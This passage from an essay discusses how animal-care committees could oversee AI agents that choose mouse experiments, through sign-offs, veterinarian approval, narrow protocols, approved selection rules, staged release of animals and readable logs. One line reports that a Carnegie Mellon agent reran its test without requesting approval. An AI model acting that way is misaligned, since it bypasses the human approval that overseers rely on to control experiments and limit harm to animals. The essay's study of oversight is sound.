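The protocol's limits cap the harm to any one mouse, but the total harm can still vary a lot. Suppose one of the epilepsy vectors makes 5% of mice seriously ill at each of the four lower doses and 20% at the highest. If the laboratory spread 600 mice evenly over the five doses, about 48 would fall ill. If an AI gave them all the highest dose, about 120 would, even though no dose exceeded the maximum. The limits also don't ensure that anyone learns anything from the experiments, which was the reason for using the mice.

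Others object that committees have no mandate over research design. The law does bar a committee from replacing the investigator's experiment with its own. Requiring that a scientist make the choice seems different, because the choice stays in the laboratory. But an investigator could argue that a rule about who must sign is a standard for the "conduct" of research, and the law bars those too.

In practice, committees come close to judging experimental design when they review the number of animals. The University of New England in Maine warns applicants that this part of the form will receive "particular scrutiny" and that the committee will want to know how they set their group sizes. At the University of Michigan, the committee may require a pilot study before it approves a project and may define the pilot's design, which is a greater intrusion than requiring the investigator's signature.

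*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* raises a more practical worry, that people who routinely approve experiments will start doing so without thinking. It also describes how waiting for approval delayed work at QuEra, a quantum computing company that let Claude work on its lasers overnight. Claude often asked for confirmation before doing anything it judged even slightly risky, and the work sometimes paused until morning because nobody was there to answer. QuEra still preferred an overly cautious agent to one that wasn't cautious enough.

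People asked to approve every trial may start doing so reflexively, which is a good reason not to ask them that often. This is less of a concern at 20 experiments a year, when the signer can read each proposal, look at earlier results and ask for a different experiment. A laboratory could check whether the signer is paying attention by occasionally slipping in a deliberately flawed proposal, such as one with no control group, and seeing whether it gets signed.

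The strongest objection is that an AI may choose better than a person and use fewer animals. EARA, a European association that advocates for animal research, expects AI agents to make animal use "more targeted" by improving experimental design and by supplying computational data before anyone needs an animal. It gives no figures, but the idea is plausible. People often design experiments poorly, judging by how few Swiss applicants described random assignment or blinding. If the AI does choose better, a tired investigator who turns down a good proposal could end up using more mice than necessary.

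But an AI that chooses experiments better doesn't automatically use fewer animals. An AI with 600 approved mice and a goal of reducing seizures has no reason to stop at 300 unless someone gives it one, so the committee should ask for a stopping rule. Requiring a person to approve each experiment would also help show whether the investigator or the AI chooses better. If the investigator records a reason for each refusal and the AI's later proposals keep proving right, the laboratory has evidence for relaxing the requirement. Nobody seems to have compared the two on live animals yet, so it would be odd to assume the result.

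### How a US committee could impose a condition

If a US committee asks an investigator to include a sign-off in the protocol application before approving it, and the investigator does, a laboratory that later skips the sign-off is departing from the protocol and risks suspension.

A condition is easiest to defend when it relates to something the regulations require the committee to judge, such as pain or the reason for the number of animals. The university can avoid the argument by adopting the requirement itself, because the prohibition in the eCFR mentions only the committee. A separate paragraph lets university officials add their own review of work the committee has approved.

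### Sign-off by the investigator

Under this design, the AI writes a page before anyone assigns mice to an experiment. The page gives the question, the groups, the doses, what each possible result would mean and the best alternative use of the same mice. A named scientist signs it or sends it back. Utrecht University requires a similar work protocol for each experiment, though its in-house welfare body also reviews the protocol.

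The signer should catch a missing control group, a needless repeat or an appetite experiment in an epilepsy study, but will miss mistakes that scientists also make. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes how the company Tetsuwan Scientific tested the precision of automated pipetting with 9,143 measured doses of liquid. Its team then found that about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. The effect is well known, but its size surprised the team, and most investigators would probably have signed that plan. An investigator who is keen on a hypothesis is also a poor judge of experiments that support it. The committee could ask for a signer from another laboratory, though this would add delay.

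Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard can work with or without a person's approval. At the University of Washington, an AI that uses it monitors a DNA-copying reaction and prompts the researcher to choose whether to stop or continue. The Carnegie Mellon agent also uses it, and reran its test without requesting approval.

A committee can probably require this sign-off now by tying it to the justification for the number of animals. For the epilepsy protocol, it looks like the best use of time among the options, since a person can review every experiment in ten hours a year.

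### A veterinarian's consent to irreversible steps

At Exin in October, a veterinarian stood beside the mouse and had to approve each irreversible step. A veterinarian in that position can catch bleeding, failing anesthesia or a misplaced needle, which an investigator signing a page the day before would miss.

The veterinarian is in a poor position to stop a pointless experiment. By the time the injection is ready, the mouse is under anesthesia with its skull open, and refusing may mean it had surgery for nothing. Objections to the choice of vector or target need to be raised before surgery begins.

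US committees have a firm legal basis for this requirement because it concerns the animal's care. Its drawback is the 450 hours it would take. The requirement makes sense for new or risky surgery, and perhaps for the first few dozen operations by a machine, but it would be hard to keep up for 600 mice.

### A narrower envelope

A committee could also approve a narrower protocol, such as one with only three of the epilepsy laboratory's 19 vectors, and require the investigator to return for approval of the rest. This limit would catch any attempt to use an unexpected vector, and software could enforce it.

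But it is a clumsy way to control which experiments the AI chooses. Even three vectors, with the same sites, doses and survival times, allow 90 combinations, and the laboratory has mice for only 60. To leave the AI no choice, the committee would have to approve a list of exactly 60 experiments. The laboratory would then need an amendment, which can take weeks, whenever a result suggested a better experiment. The limit would also restrict a careful human investigator as much as an AI.

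Committees may do this today for a reason related to the animals, such as poor safety data on the other 16 vectors. Distrust of the AI's scientific taste would be a weaker reason.

### Approving the selection rule

In an adaptive clinical trial, researchers change the design as results come in, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working or assigning more new patients to the treatment that looks best. They write the rules for these changes before the first patient joins. An ethics board reviews the rules along with the rest of the plan and doesn't vote again each time researchers use them to change which treatment the next patient gets.

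An animal committee could treat an AI the same way. The staged plan for the epilepsy protocol already contains such a rule. The nerve-stimulation experiments use Bayesian optimization, and the committee could read its formula and ask what happens when it gives exploration more weight than the animal's comfort.

A language model has no comparable rule for a committee to read. Exin's three models picked three different brain regions for the same goal, so a committee that approved only the instruction would not have known which region it was approving. It would need to know the model and version, and to see the full instructions and some practice runs on old data. Researchers would then have to submit any change of model for review.

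At QuEra, Claude developed a program that restores a laser's lost lock, but what runs on the bench is an ordinary script that people can inspect. The script succeeded in 695 of 700 tests and did not report a false success in the other five. An animal laboratory could likewise have an AI draft the rule for selecting experiments, get the committee's approval and let ordinary software apply it. The laboratory would lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

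Checking whether the AI followed the rule would show if it had skipped a stage or given the worst vector another forty mice, but would not reveal a bad choice that the rule itself produced. With only ten mice per vector in the first stage, the wrong four vectors could advance by chance alone. The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because patients, unlike mice, can refuse to join a trial or leave it.

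Committees can already ask for the rule as part of the "complete description" of how the laboratory will use the animals and the reason for their number. They couldn't reject a rule merely because another would find the best vector sooner.

### Releasing animals in stages

The committee could approve 190 mice for the first stage of the epilepsy work, look at the results, and then decide on the next 360 and the last 50. Forsyth's *Pilot Studies Policy* (2024) is a precedent, requiring the applicant to describe the whole study but limiting approval to the animals in the pilot, typically 10 to 20 mice or rats.

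Federal rules don't recognize "provisional" approval, as OPRR, OLAW's predecessor, reminded institutions in 1993, so the committee can't approve the first release on that basis. The first 190 mice need a full approval, and the next 360 need another. The committee should also specify that it will review each release itself. Otherwise staff might add the mice under a general policy on animal numbers without looking at the results.

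Staged release would expose a pattern of poor choices, such as an AI that keeps testing the same vector, before the AI used up every mouse. It wouldn't protect the mice in the current stage, so the early stages should be small. It would also do little for an experiment like Exin's in December, which used one mouse and thousands of trials. A nightly limit on trials, with a person reading the results each morning, would help more there.

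### Logs that monitors can read

The option that requires the least work is to keep a record of what the AI proposed, why, what it rejected and what happened next. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a transcript of an agent's conversation isn't evidence of what the instruments did, so the record should also include the doses the equipment logged and any changes people made.

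A monitor with a year of such records could see trends that no single proposal would reveal, such as doses rising toward the maximum or a gradual drift away from epilepsy. But the monitor sees them only after the experiments have been done, and has to find time to read the log. US committees can require these records as a condition of approval and examine them at their six-monthly inspections. If the log shows only experiments that are within the protocol but of little scientific interest, the committee can at least raise this when the investigator next requests more mice.

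Combined with a sign-off, the log would also show how often a scientist who reads an AI's proposals turns one down.
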